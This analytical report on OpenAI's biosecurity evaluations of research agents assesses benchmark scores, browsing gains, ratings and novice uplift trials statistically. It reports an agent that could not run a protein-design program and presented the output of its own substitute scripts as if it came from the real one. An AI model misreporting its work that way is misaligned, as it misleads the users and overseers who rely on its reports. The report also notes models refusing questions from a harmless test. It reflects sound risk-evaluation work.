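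For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for biology, and removed the answer options. Each question presents a common published protocol with a serious error, describes the resulting laboratory outcome, and asks how to fix the procedure. Removing the options made the test much harder. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, o1-preview had scored 81% on the multiple-choice version and human experts with access to Google about 79%, so that version could no longer show that models fell short of experts.

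Ho and Berg object that the errors are artificial, and that a real attacker could read the correct protocol. A research agent should also be able to find the original, compare it with the altered version and spot the change, so the 1-point gain from browsing is surprisingly small. The agent may not have tried this, or may have found several versions of the protocol and been unable to tell which difference mattered. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, because the pre-mitigation model scored no higher than the released one.

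### Know-how and textbook facts

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people usually learn by doing and rarely write down. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote questions about steps in creating a biological threat where someone without this knowledge would be held up. To answer some of them, a person outside the field would have to know the right people or track down researchers who wrote relevant papers. Others depend on experience that comes only from trying the protocol.

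OpenAI lists deep research's scores "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, but also reports a 4-point gain from browsing. OpenAI probably reversed the two scores, which would make 72% the score with browsing. That score is above the 80th percentile of individual PhD experts (63%) but below the expert consensus.

Browsing should not have helped if nobody had written these answers down. A real gain would mean that some of the knowledge is in print or that the agent can infer it from published work, and that obscurity protects this knowledge less than the test assumes. But the questions are multiple choice, so the agent may need only enough background to eliminate the wrong options. Ho and Berg add that such questions generally cannot test the hands-on skill that comes from lab practice.

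The test also does little to distinguish models with different ratings. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, GPT-4o scored 66.7% on it in September 2024, when OpenAI rated the model Low for CBRN. If the questions have not changed, the scores of GPT-4o and deep research with browsing differ by only about 5 points.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Deep research scored 90% on the biology questions with browsing, compared with 86% for o1 and o3-mini. Browsing accounted for 3 points, so the released agent scored about 87% offline, almost the same as the older models. Ho and Berg describe the questions as closer to a science quiz than to real tasks. Search should supply this kind of knowledge most easily, but the models already had most of it.

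### How much a few points can show

Each score comes from a limited set of questions, and another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. If a model scores *p* on *n* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of deep research's 28% score on ProtocolQA is √(0.28 × 0.72/108) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 20% to 36%. This is below the median expert's 42%, so the agent was probably worse than a typical expert at this task, although the expert baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 19 people.

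The 1-point gain from browsing amounts to about one question. If the runs with and without browsing had used separate sets of 108 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points. They used the same set, so only the questions on which the two runs disagree affect the difference, and the comparison is more precise. If browsing corrected 11 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, for example, the standard error would be √21/108, or about 4 points, and the 95% interval would run from −7 to +9 points. The test could therefore have missed a considerable benefit from browsing, or some harm.

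OpenAI's own confidence intervals leave out this kind of error, so they cannot support a conclusion about laboratory troubleshooting in general.

BioLP-Bench has 800 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for a score near 40%. But the questions come from only 11 protocols, an average of 73 each, and a model that understands one protocol may do well on many of its questions. If answers within a protocol had a correlation of just 0.05, the 800 questions would be equivalent to about 174 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to 3.7 points, nearly twice the reported gain from browsing.

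OpenAI does not report the number of tacit knowledge questions. If browsing changed whether the agent was right on a fifth of them, the test would need about 500 questions for a 4-point gain to be two standard errors above zero.

WMDP Biology has 1,520 questions, enough to detect a small effect, and gives the clearest statistical result of these tests. The agent scored 3 points higher with browsing, a gain of about 46 questions. The standard error of the difference is at most about 1.2 points if the two runs tend to get the same questions right, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The error rate fell from about 13% offline to 10% with browsing, a reduction of nearly a quarter. But the questions are public, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could have read online discussion of them, so it could have been looking up answers.

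Together, the results are slightly stronger evidence that browsing helps than any one result alone. All five reported differences favour browsing, which would happen about one time in 32 if the direction were random. Two of the five come from held-out questions. Browsing probably gave a modest benefit, but the scores don't show whether it was closer to 1 point or to 8. None of these tests selects for questions that depend on an obscure paper, so a small average gain could also hide a large gain on the few that do.

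### Novel threats, and nuclear ones

OpenAI also tested whether deep research could help design a new biological threat, which multiple-choice tests cannot measure. Biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, explored 31 design scenarios with the pre-mitigation model. They rated none of the conversations High or Critical.

The experts saw a meaningful improvement over o1. They found that o1 was good at collecting relevant biological knowledge, but that deep research could also connect knowledge from disparate sources and apply it in a new way. It still could not produce an answer that they judged both novel and technically feasible. In the earlier exercise with o1, Signature Science had rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low. OpenAI did not publish the same breakdown for deep research, so readers cannot tell whether the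 better reasoning moved scenarios from Low to Medium.

These comments bear more directly on literature synthesis than any of the test scores, but they compare two different models, and OpenAI does not describe repeating the exercise with the browser off. None of the 31 scenarios was rated High, but even if they were a random sample of what experts might try, the true rate of High results could be as high as 9%.

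For radiological and nuclear threats, OpenAI used two held-out sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. On 222 questions about nuclear engineering, the released agent with browsing scored 3 percentage points higher than o1, or about seven questions. On 87 questions that demand expert or tacit knowledge, it scored 74%, the highest of any model tested, with a standard error of nearly 5 points. OpenAI did not report how much browsing changed the scores on either set. It concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon, but added that it had used no classified information and so could not test some steps. Knowledge is a smaller part of the obstacle than it is in biology because, as OpenAI noted, fissile material and the facilities to process it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to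 hide.

### Why OpenAI chose Medium

OpenAI's tests covered both routes to a High rating under the beta framework. The novelty exercise concerned whether the model could help experts develop a novel threat, and the laboratory tests concerned whether it could help people with only basic training.

OpenAI rated deep research Medium because the model could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. It had explained o1's Medium rating in almost the same words in December 2024. The *o3-mini System Card* also records a Medium rating for CBRN. Browsing therefore didn't raise deep research to a higher level, and the rating doesn't show how much danger browsing added.

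The evidence that such models help experts was also more direct for o1 than for deep research. OpenAI had six biology experts answer long-form questions over a week with o1's help. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet, mainly because it sped up their searching, and two said it helped significantly by supplying information they would not have found online. OpenAI describes no similar exercise with deep research. However, much of o1's value to these experts was faster research, so it would have been strange to rate a newer model with web access any lower.

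In February, OpenAI changed its warning about novices. In the o1 card, it had argued that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. In the deep research card, OpenAI dropped that sentence and wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future.

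OpenAI did not name the tests behind this warning. The likely candidates are those on which deep research beat the human baseline: virology troubleshooting, BioLP-Bench and the comparison with individual experts on tacit knowledge. Among the tests with a human baseline, the agent clearly trailed a typical expert only on ProtocolQA.

That is weak evidence for ruling out High. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argues that a test can show that a model can't help novices only if the test is clearly easier than helping them and the model clearly fails it. Deep research failed ProtocolQA, but fixing an artificial error without multiple-choice options isn't obviously easier than coaching a novice, who can ask follow-up questions, report what happened and try again. Ho and Berg argue that high scores are also inconclusive, because written questions omit so much of the real work, though they consider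 a poor score good evidence of little added danger.

OpenAI also consulted a separate group of experts, who had limited use of both versions of deep research and saw the test results. They concluded that its current capabilities would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This conclusion supports a rating below High but does not quite match the threshold, because a model could give meaningful help to a capable or persistent novice without fully enabling the average one.

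OpenAI responded to its warning by investing more in safeguards and harder tests. It also called for wider preparation for a world where the information needed to create such threats is much easier to get, including better physical security for the materials involved.

### The finished o3 on the same tests

Seven weeks later, OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which gives results for the finished version of the model behind deep research. It kept four of the six biology tests and dropped BioLP-Bench and WMDP Biology. It also included no nuclear tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had just moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a group of risks that needed more research before OpenAI would track them formally.

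The February card doesn't compare the research agent with its base model. Comparing deep research with the finished o3 comes close, but deep research ran on an early o3, and the finished o3 had further training and its own web browsing. Any of these changes could account for a difference between them.

On the long-form questions, a helpful-only version of o3 scored above 20% at every stage, as deep research had. On virology, OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat the human average of 40%. That is weak evidence about o3, since even GPT-4o had scored about 41%.

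The tacit knowledge test gives the most useful comparison of scores with and without browsing. Browsing raised the score of the release version of o3 by 7 points and that of deep research by 4, but made no difference to o4-mini. A general model therefore gained at least as much from browsing as the agent OpenAI had trained specifically for research, so there is no sign here that this training made search more useful for biology. Perhaps stronger models get more out of what they read, which would explain why the smaller o4-mini gained nothing. Sampling error could also account for much of the difference between the three results.

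On ProtocolQA, the helpful-only o3 with browsing was the only model to beat the median expert, scoring 43% against 42%. This lead was far smaller than the standard error of nearly 5 points. But the score was far above deep research's 28%, and a model with web access seemed to be catching up with a typical PhD scientist at laboratory troubleshooting.

In the July 2025 ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI plotted a lower score for the same version of o3 and attributed the drop to "further decontamination efforts". With that correction, every model scored below the median expert. OpenAI did not say what it had removed, but some of o3's apparent skill had evidently come from material that gave away answers.

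The correction also weakens OpenAI's February conclusion that contamination had little effect on deep research's ProtocolQA score. OpenAI based this on the fact that browsing raised the score by only 1 point. The conclusion may still be correct, because deep research could have missed contaminating material that o3 later found. But the o3 result shows that a model with a browser could find such material, and a 1-point difference on 108 questions is too imprecise to show that deep research never used it.

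OpenAI did not rate o3 High in biology. It repeated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but gave no Medium rating because the new framework had removed that level.

OpenAI has since used the same tests on much stronger models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card includes the virology, ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge tests alongside a newer troubleshooting benchmark. ProtocolQA also appears in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model specialised for biology. OpenAI rated that model High in biology and chemistry but below Critical.

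## Expert tests of tasks that depend on searching the literature

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, SecureBio tested it on ten biology questions whose answers were in particular publications. The broader biology tests did not single out questions of this kind. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This is the most direct evidence in OpenAI's cards that an agent's ability to search and combine literature helps in biology, but ten questions is a very small sample.

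OpenAI's own tests, which reused four of its question sets for deep research, showed much less change. With browsing, the helpful-only agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the highest score on ProtocolQA but still fell below the median expert. On the long-form threat questions, it scored above 20% at every stage, as deep research and o3 had.

OpenAI saw "some uplift from browsing" on the tacit knowledge questions. More than a year later, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6 Astra card that this test has 60 questions. If it had the same number in February 2025, deep research's 4-point gain from browsing came from two or three questions.

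### Questions chosen for their dependence on papers

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group used a helpful-only version of the agent through the ChatGPT website. They entered questions by hand, so they could try only a small selection from each of their tests.

The testers wanted to know whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not, so they picked "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most 3 of 10 runs, and "control" questions, which it always got right. At least one human expert had answered each of these questions correctly. For the fourth test, World-Class Biology, they instead chose only questions that relied mainly on a thorough literature search.

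| Test | Subject | Questions tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 15 hard, 10 control | Same pattern as o3: failed the hard questions, answered the controls |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge about high-risk pathogens | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after the product changed |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory work | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after the product changed |
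| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 10 that depend on the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

SecureBio built World-Class Biology from scenarios and experiments supplied by very experienced biologists. It covers advanced biology that only a few scientists know, and serves as a harmless stand-in for riskier work. Some of the ten selected questions can be answered from a single publication, while others required the agent to combine information from a specific set of papers. O3 usually got all of these questions wrong.

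SecureBio wanted to measure skill at finding and understanding the right paper, so finding the answer online does not contaminate this test the way a published solution contaminates a hacking challenge. The score would be misleading only if the agent had found SecureBio's own answers.

SecureBio concluded that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gain little from retrieving and analysing several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that gain a lot. It considered some of the resulting capabilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious actor.

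### How much ten questions can show

If the agent had been no better than o3 and had a 15% chance on each question, the probability of at least four correct answers would be:

1 − Σ (from *k* = 0 to 3) C(10, *k*) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.05

So luck alone would produce a result this good about one time in 20. The questions probably weren't equally difficult for o3, which makes luck a slightly less likely explanation. For example, if o3 had a 30% chance on five of them and no chance on the others, the probability would fall to about 3%. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the 95% interval for a score of 4 out of 10 runs from about 12% to 74%.

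The way SecureBio chose the questions is a bigger problem. When testers select questions that a model failed, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the model would do better on a second try. If SecureBio used the same ten runs to select the questions and to calculate o3's average, that average of 1.5 is too low. A true success rate of 20% would give four or more correct answers 12% of the time, and a rate of 25% would give them 22% of the time.

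Even without bad luck, a different model of equal ability will tend to score higher than o3 on questions chosen this way, because its strengths and weaknesses differ from o3's and the selection leaves out the questions on which o3 would have beaten it.

SecureBio also chose the hard virology questions because o3 had failed them, so they provide a partial check on both problems. If selection alone explained the agent's success on the literature questions, it should have gained on the virology questions too, but it didn't. Suppose the agent failed all 15, as OpenAI's description suggests. If the type of question made no difference, all four of its successes among the 25 questions would fall in the literature group only about 1.7% of the time. The two tests differ in format and difficulty, but the comparison supports SecureBio's view that the agent gained mainly where it could use the literature.

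Failing all 15 questions does not show that the agent gained nothing on virology, because a model with an 18% chance of answering each question correctly would still fail all 15 about 5% of the time.

The reason for the difference between the agent's and o3's results is also unclear, because OpenAI does not say whether o3 could search the web in these runs. If it couldn't, the difference combines the effects of web access and OpenAI's further training. If it could, the agent was better at using the same web, which would be stronger evidence for the value of training a model to do research. OpenAI also does not say whether SecureBio used a helpful-only version of o3. If it did not, refusals may have lowered o3's score, since some later OpenAI models refused about 16% of World-Class Biology even though the test is harmless.

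SecureBio also chose questions on which an agent that searches well should do best, so the gain across biology is probably smaller than 25 percentage points. World-Class Biology had 96 questions by April 2026. If it was the same size in 2025, and the agent gained 2.5 correct answers on these ten questions and none on the rest, its overall score would have risen by 2.6 points. OpenAI reported differences of about that size between deep research with and without browsing.

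### The product changed during testing

The agent's behaviour changed while SecureBio was running the human pathogen and molecular biology tests. It had been carrying out long sequences of searches, reasoning and code, but then it usually answered after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's.

These two tests are therefore not reliable evidence of whether research helps with pathogens or laboratory work. They show how much a score can depend on the way a company runs its product. The agent did worse when it stopped doing long research, as one would expect if the research was helping, but other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

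Testers need to base a safety rating on the version that searches longest, because a later update could restore the longer searches. SecureBio noticed the shorter searches because people were watching the agent work. An automated test that recorded only the answers could easily have reported the lower scores as the agent's real ability.

### Practical tasks and invented results

SecureBio also tried the agent on computer-based tasks where tools such as web search could help. In one, the agent wrote code for a routine kind of DNA design and got a perfect score in nearly every run. Another simulated an attempt to get around a control on access to pathogens. The agent partly succeeded and avoided an error that had often stopped earlier models.

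On the third task, the agent had to use a specialised program for designing proteins. It could not install or run the program, so it researched the subject and wrote its own substitute scripts. It then presented their output as if it had come from the real program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

Better literature search can make an invented result harder for a novice to spot, since accurate background and real citations may make it seem credible. This failure also limits how much the agent could help with tasks that require specialist software.

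### What the experts found by hand

Two PhD virologists at SecureBio spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses. They found that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to reach.

Deep research agents could also combine background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical help in a single conversation, and SecureBio thought this gave a clearer path to potential harm. The agent could do some of the planning that a person using separate searches has to do, such as working out what to ask next and how the answers fit together. Tests made up of single questions would not measure this benefit.

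OpenAI separately invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. On tasks such as retrieving and troubleshooting protocols, they judged its average performance equivalent to a subject-matter expert's. It did worse on tasks that required it to use tools, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. Across the tasks they attempted, the experts rated its success at an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

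That number is hard to compare with a test score because it is the opinion of seven people about tasks they had tried, and they did not attempt a matching set of tasks without the agent. Their written findings are more useful. They thought the agent could substantially help graduate students and researchers moving from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement, and that it might reduce days of research to minutes.

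The experts were more doubtful about beginners, who would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The agent also gave incorrect details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. Such an error could easily outweigh the time saved on reading. But the experts thought the real threat came from a resourceful, persistent novice. Someone like that may eventually discover which details are wrong.

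These were experts' estimates of how much other people would benefit. OpenAI also ran a more direct test, in which novices took a quiz with and without the agent, and found no large benefit.

### No clear gain in designing new threats

Experts from Signature Science, who had tested deep research in February, also revisited novel threats. They found that the pre-mitigation agent could effectively synthesise published literature on the subject but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous.

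OpenAI reported only that none of the conversations reached Critical, whereas in February it had ruled out High as well. The difference might mean that some conversations reached High, but it might also reflect the change of framework.

Like deep research, the agent could connect published findings but could not turn them into a workable new threat. SecureBio's literature questions tested only the ability to connect findings. That ability could still matter for a High rating, because the rating concerns known threats.

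### Why OpenAI treated the agent as High

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The company did so without definitive evidence because the agent had improved incrementally on models that were already "on the cusp" of the threshold. The company argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model past it.

This reasoning addresses a weakness in comparing every model only with the one before it. Suppose ten successive models each gain 3 points on a test, which is within the margin of error. No single comparison would justify a new rating, even though the last model would be 30 points better than the original. OpenAI's tests of written answers were also poor at locating a threshold that concerns what novices can do.

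The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If the agent was below the threshold, treating it as High meant unnecessary safeguards and some refused requests from legitimate scientists. If it was above the threshold and OpenAI had not treated it as High, the company would have released a dangerous capability without the protections its own policy required.

The decision was expected, because OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a June 2025 post, had repeated the company's February forecast that upcoming models would reach the High capability level.

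The High rating is weak evidence about the effect of searching the literature. OpenAI based it on the combined progress of its models and did not identify a contribution from search. SecureBio's findings may have influenced the decision, but so may improvements in the underlying model. OpenAI also applied the rating as a precaution because it could not comfortably rule out High capability, not because it had measured that capability.

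### The objection that the agent finds only public information

When ChatGPT Agent came out, Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, disputed the view that a research agent adds little danger if it only finds published information. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Barak thought it might have been true in 2024 that models only provided what people could find by searching, but that it was "definitely not true today". He cited the results of evaluations by OpenAI and its outside experts.

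In the published tests of ChatGPT agent, SecureBio chose its ten literature questions because the answers were in published papers. Signature Science found that the agent gave no significant help with novel design beyond existing resources. Neither result shows the agent supplying dangerous information that a capable person could not have found.

Public information can still be difficult to use. Someone has to know that a paper exists, recognise that it matters, understand it, and reconcile it with other papers that use different methods or reach different conclusions. An expert can do this slowly, but a novice may not know which terms to search for or which sources to trust. An agent that does most of this work can provide real help even if it uses only public information.

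The experts' findings fit this argument better because they describe faster research, easier access to obscure papers and several steps combined in one request. The 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework already accounts for part of the objection, since an agent that only returned what a search engine finds would not qualify as High.

Barak's second argument depends less on whether the information is public. According to Nolan, Barak said materials are less of a barrier to biological threats than to nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, the agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's.

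If people are held back by a lack of knowledge, a better research agent could be dangerous even when every source is public. It would help much less if they lack laboratory skill, which OpenAI's seven experts thought novices would still need. Barak also acknowledged that OpenAI could not be sure about novices.

### How the models of 2026 compare

By 2026, OpenAI's general models were doing much better on the specialist questions on which ChatGPT agent had stood out. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. The later version scored 53.2% on the full World-Class Biology test and outperformed every human expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

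The scores below come from SecureBio's tests of successive OpenAI models.

| Model | World-Class Biology | Virology Capabilities Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 68% | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Lower than GPT-6 Astra | about 61% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the scores of the two newest models, so those scores may cover a different mix of questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5 rather than 53.2%. The difference may come from SecureBio testing another version or scoring refusals differently.

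Still, scores on practical virology generally kept rising, while scores on rare specialist knowledge peaked with GPT-5.6 Sol and then fell. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar earlier finding from government evaluators at CAISI, who tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security and found no broad increase over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

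In SecureBio's manual tests of GPT-5.5, three experts spent about 22 hours with the two versions. The models assembled complicated stem-cell protocols from the literature and added troubleshooting advice. They also pointed out where papers disagreed and identified relevant differences between the experiments. They were more likely than o3 to state that they might invent a name or a paper if they guessed.

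They still misread some papers. The later version occasionally made claims that the cited paper did not support, and it reinforced the false conclusion under further questioning until the expert pointed out the error. Such errors disadvantage novices more than experts.

SecureBio thought GPT-5.5's refusals would have a similar effect. The models tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details, which probably limited their help to novices. People with experience could do more with the high-level advice, so SecureBio still considered sophisticated planning by experts an important concern.

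### Still High, and still a precaution

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating. GPT-6 Astra is also rated High, and EconoTimes reports the same rating for both GPT-6.2 models. None of these models has reached Critical in this category.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four question sets as indicators of High capability. It published each score in two forms because the model refused many questions. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it is an upper bound.

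| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about errors in protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and never put online, so a search cannot find the original procedure. The model passed this test and the virology test even with every refusal counted as a failure. It passed the tacit knowledge test only after the adjustment, which counted about 16 refusals as correct answers.

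On ProtocolQA, GPT-6 Astra scored 13 points higher than deep research had in February 2025, but only about as well as the median expert. This result is odd because the model was far ahead of experts in virology troubleshooting, and it seems unlikely that such a model is only average at laboratory work in general. This is another reason to doubt that a low score on ProtocolQA can rule out High.

OpenAI decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution, and said future laboratory studies might change this decision. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, it still had not established that its models met the definition of High. But the written evidence had become much stronger, and it no longer came from an agent built specially for research.

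For the Critical level, OpenAI has moved towards tests whose answers a model cannot look up in the literature, though it can still use published work to reason about them. Three new tests for GPT-6 Astra used unpublished data from outside scientists and required the model to predict experimental results. The model fell short of OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all three, and on an older protein prediction test for which it had web access.

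*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test based on 21 private results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and details of an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Other new tests cover the invention of computational methods and simulated laboratory work.

### Whether search has less left to add

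A model that already knows the contents of a paper gains little by finding it. Suppose that a model answers a share *k* of questions from memory, and that search lets it answer a share *r* of the remaining ones. Search then adds:

*r*(1 − *k*)

If o3 answered its 15% of the literature questions from memory, and search accounted for ChatGPT agent's whole 25-point advantage, then *k* was 0.15 and *r* was about 0.29. With the same *r*, search would add only about 12 points for a model that could answer 60% from memory.

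The rise in World-Class Biology scores suggests that something like this has happened. But SecureBio's 2026 scores cover the full test, not just the ten questions it gave ChatGPT agent, and they do not compare the same model with and without search. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% both with and without Codex, the software that lets it work as a coding agent. This suggests that the extra scaffolding did not help on this test. SecureBio's summary does not mention web access in either setup, so the result does not measure the effect of search.

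A stronger model may also be better at searching, which would raise *r*. It may choose better search terms, notice when two papers conflict, and recognise a useful detail in a long article. The 2025 tacit knowledge results for o3 and o4-mini suggest this, but 60 questions are too few for a firm conclusion. In the example above, search would still add 25 points to the stronger model's score if *r* rose from 0.29 to about 0.63.

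Even the best of these models gets about a third of World-Class Biology wrong, so search could improve the scores. Some of the missed questions may depend on papers published after training ended, or on hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out of the training data. Others may require judgement that no publication provides, and search would help little with those.

Agents can also benefit from literature in ways that question-and-answer tests don't capture. SecureBio's ReproBAIT test asks an agent to reproduce a biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. On six tasks, the helpful-only GPT-6 Astra recovered 83% of the tools' published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded the published performance on some tasks. If stronger models also get more out of the same papers in other areas of biology, the ability to act on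 a paper may become more important over time, and finding it less so.

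## Trials of whether people do better with these tools

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

A model's score can overstate or understate how much a person gains from using the model. A novice may miss an error in the answer, or could have found the same answer with a search engine. But someone who compares several answers and rejects the bad ones may do better than the model alone. To measure this gain, called uplift, researchers need a control group that works without the tool.

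### OpenAI's quizzes for novices

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about creating biological threats, using either the internet alone or the internet and a research version of GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

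For the July 2025 ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI tested contractors who had studied science or engineering subjects other than biology. Each spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and one about anthrax. Each quiz required 10 to 15 long answers, and graders gave partial credit for specificity and completeness. Participants could use search engines but no language model for the first quiz, and could also use the agent for the second.

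| Quiz | Search engine only | With ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Judging by the group sizes, 48 people apparently took the anthrax quiz first and the abrin quiz second, while the others took them in the opposite order. If so, each row compares two different sets of people, and one set may have been better at such quizzes. Averaging the two rows cancels any fixed difference in ability between the sets and leaves a gain of about 2.5 percentage points. It doesn't cancel the effects of practice or tiredness, because everyone used the agent second.

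The time limit gave participants only four to six minutes per answer. A single deep research run can take longer than that, so they had little time to run long searches and follow up on the results.

Participants used a version of the agent with safety training and early filters. OpenAI had no comparison group using a helpful-only version, so the study measures the agent and its safeguards together. A small effect could mean that the agent had little to add, that it refused to help, or that novices used it badly. The experts who thought the agent could provide substantial help had used a helpful-only version.

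OpenAI listed the study among its safeguard tests and later cited it as evidence that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous information from many small requests. The study was a one-hour quiz, which is a weak test of this because OpenAI's own threat model assumes that such an effort would take weeks or months.

### What the statistics can rule out

OpenAI chose a sample large enough to detect what it called a large effect, a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If *d* is 0.6 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the agent scores higher than about 73% of people without it.

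OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and reported *p*-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. This means that if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, about 95% of such studies would have shown a larger gain than this one did on abrin, and about 99% on anthrax. The results therefore count against a large effect, though the abrin result only just meets the usual 5% standard. They don't show that the effect was zero, which OpenAI did not test.

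The published intervals make it possible to estimate the effect. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. The standard deviations for the abrin quiz are therefore:

Without the agent: 4.3 × √38 / 1.96 ≈ 13.5 points

With the agent: 7.9 × √48 / 1.96 ≈ 27.9 points

Combining them, with weights for the group sizes, gives:

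√[(37 × 13.5² + 47 × 27.9²) / 84] ≈ 22.7 points

*d* ≈ (50.5 − 44.7) / 22.7 ≈ 0.26

The standard error of *d* is about 0.22, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.68. The agent may have slightly lowered scores, made no difference, or raised them by slightly more than OpenAI's benchmark. For anthrax, the same calculation gives a *d* of −0.03, with an interval from about −0.48 to 0.41.

If the true effect were 0.26, a study of this size would show a statistically significant gain only about a third of the time, even with a one-sided test. OpenAI's statement that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift" is therefore compatible with a real but modest benefit.

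Scores on the abrin quiz also varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. Some people may have learned to get a great deal from the agent while others got nothing, which would matter because an average doesn't show how well the most successful users did. But the 48 people who apparently used the agent for abrin also varied widely on anthrax without it, so the group may just have been more mixed.

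### Novices with several models at once

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains when novices had more time and a choice of models. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds and spent two months answering written questions, alternately with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer computer-based task, with or without models.

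The control condition allowed ordinary internet searches but no AI summaries. In the other condition, participants could also use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, several versions of Claude and Gemini Deep Research. They had up to 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question, six hours for a World-Class Biology question and 13 hours for the longest task.

| Benchmark | Internet only | With models | Other results |
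| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | Experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | Experts 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower than with models | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%; a model alone 49.2% |
| World-Class Biology | Lower than with models | Higher than without | Scores with models rose over the session |
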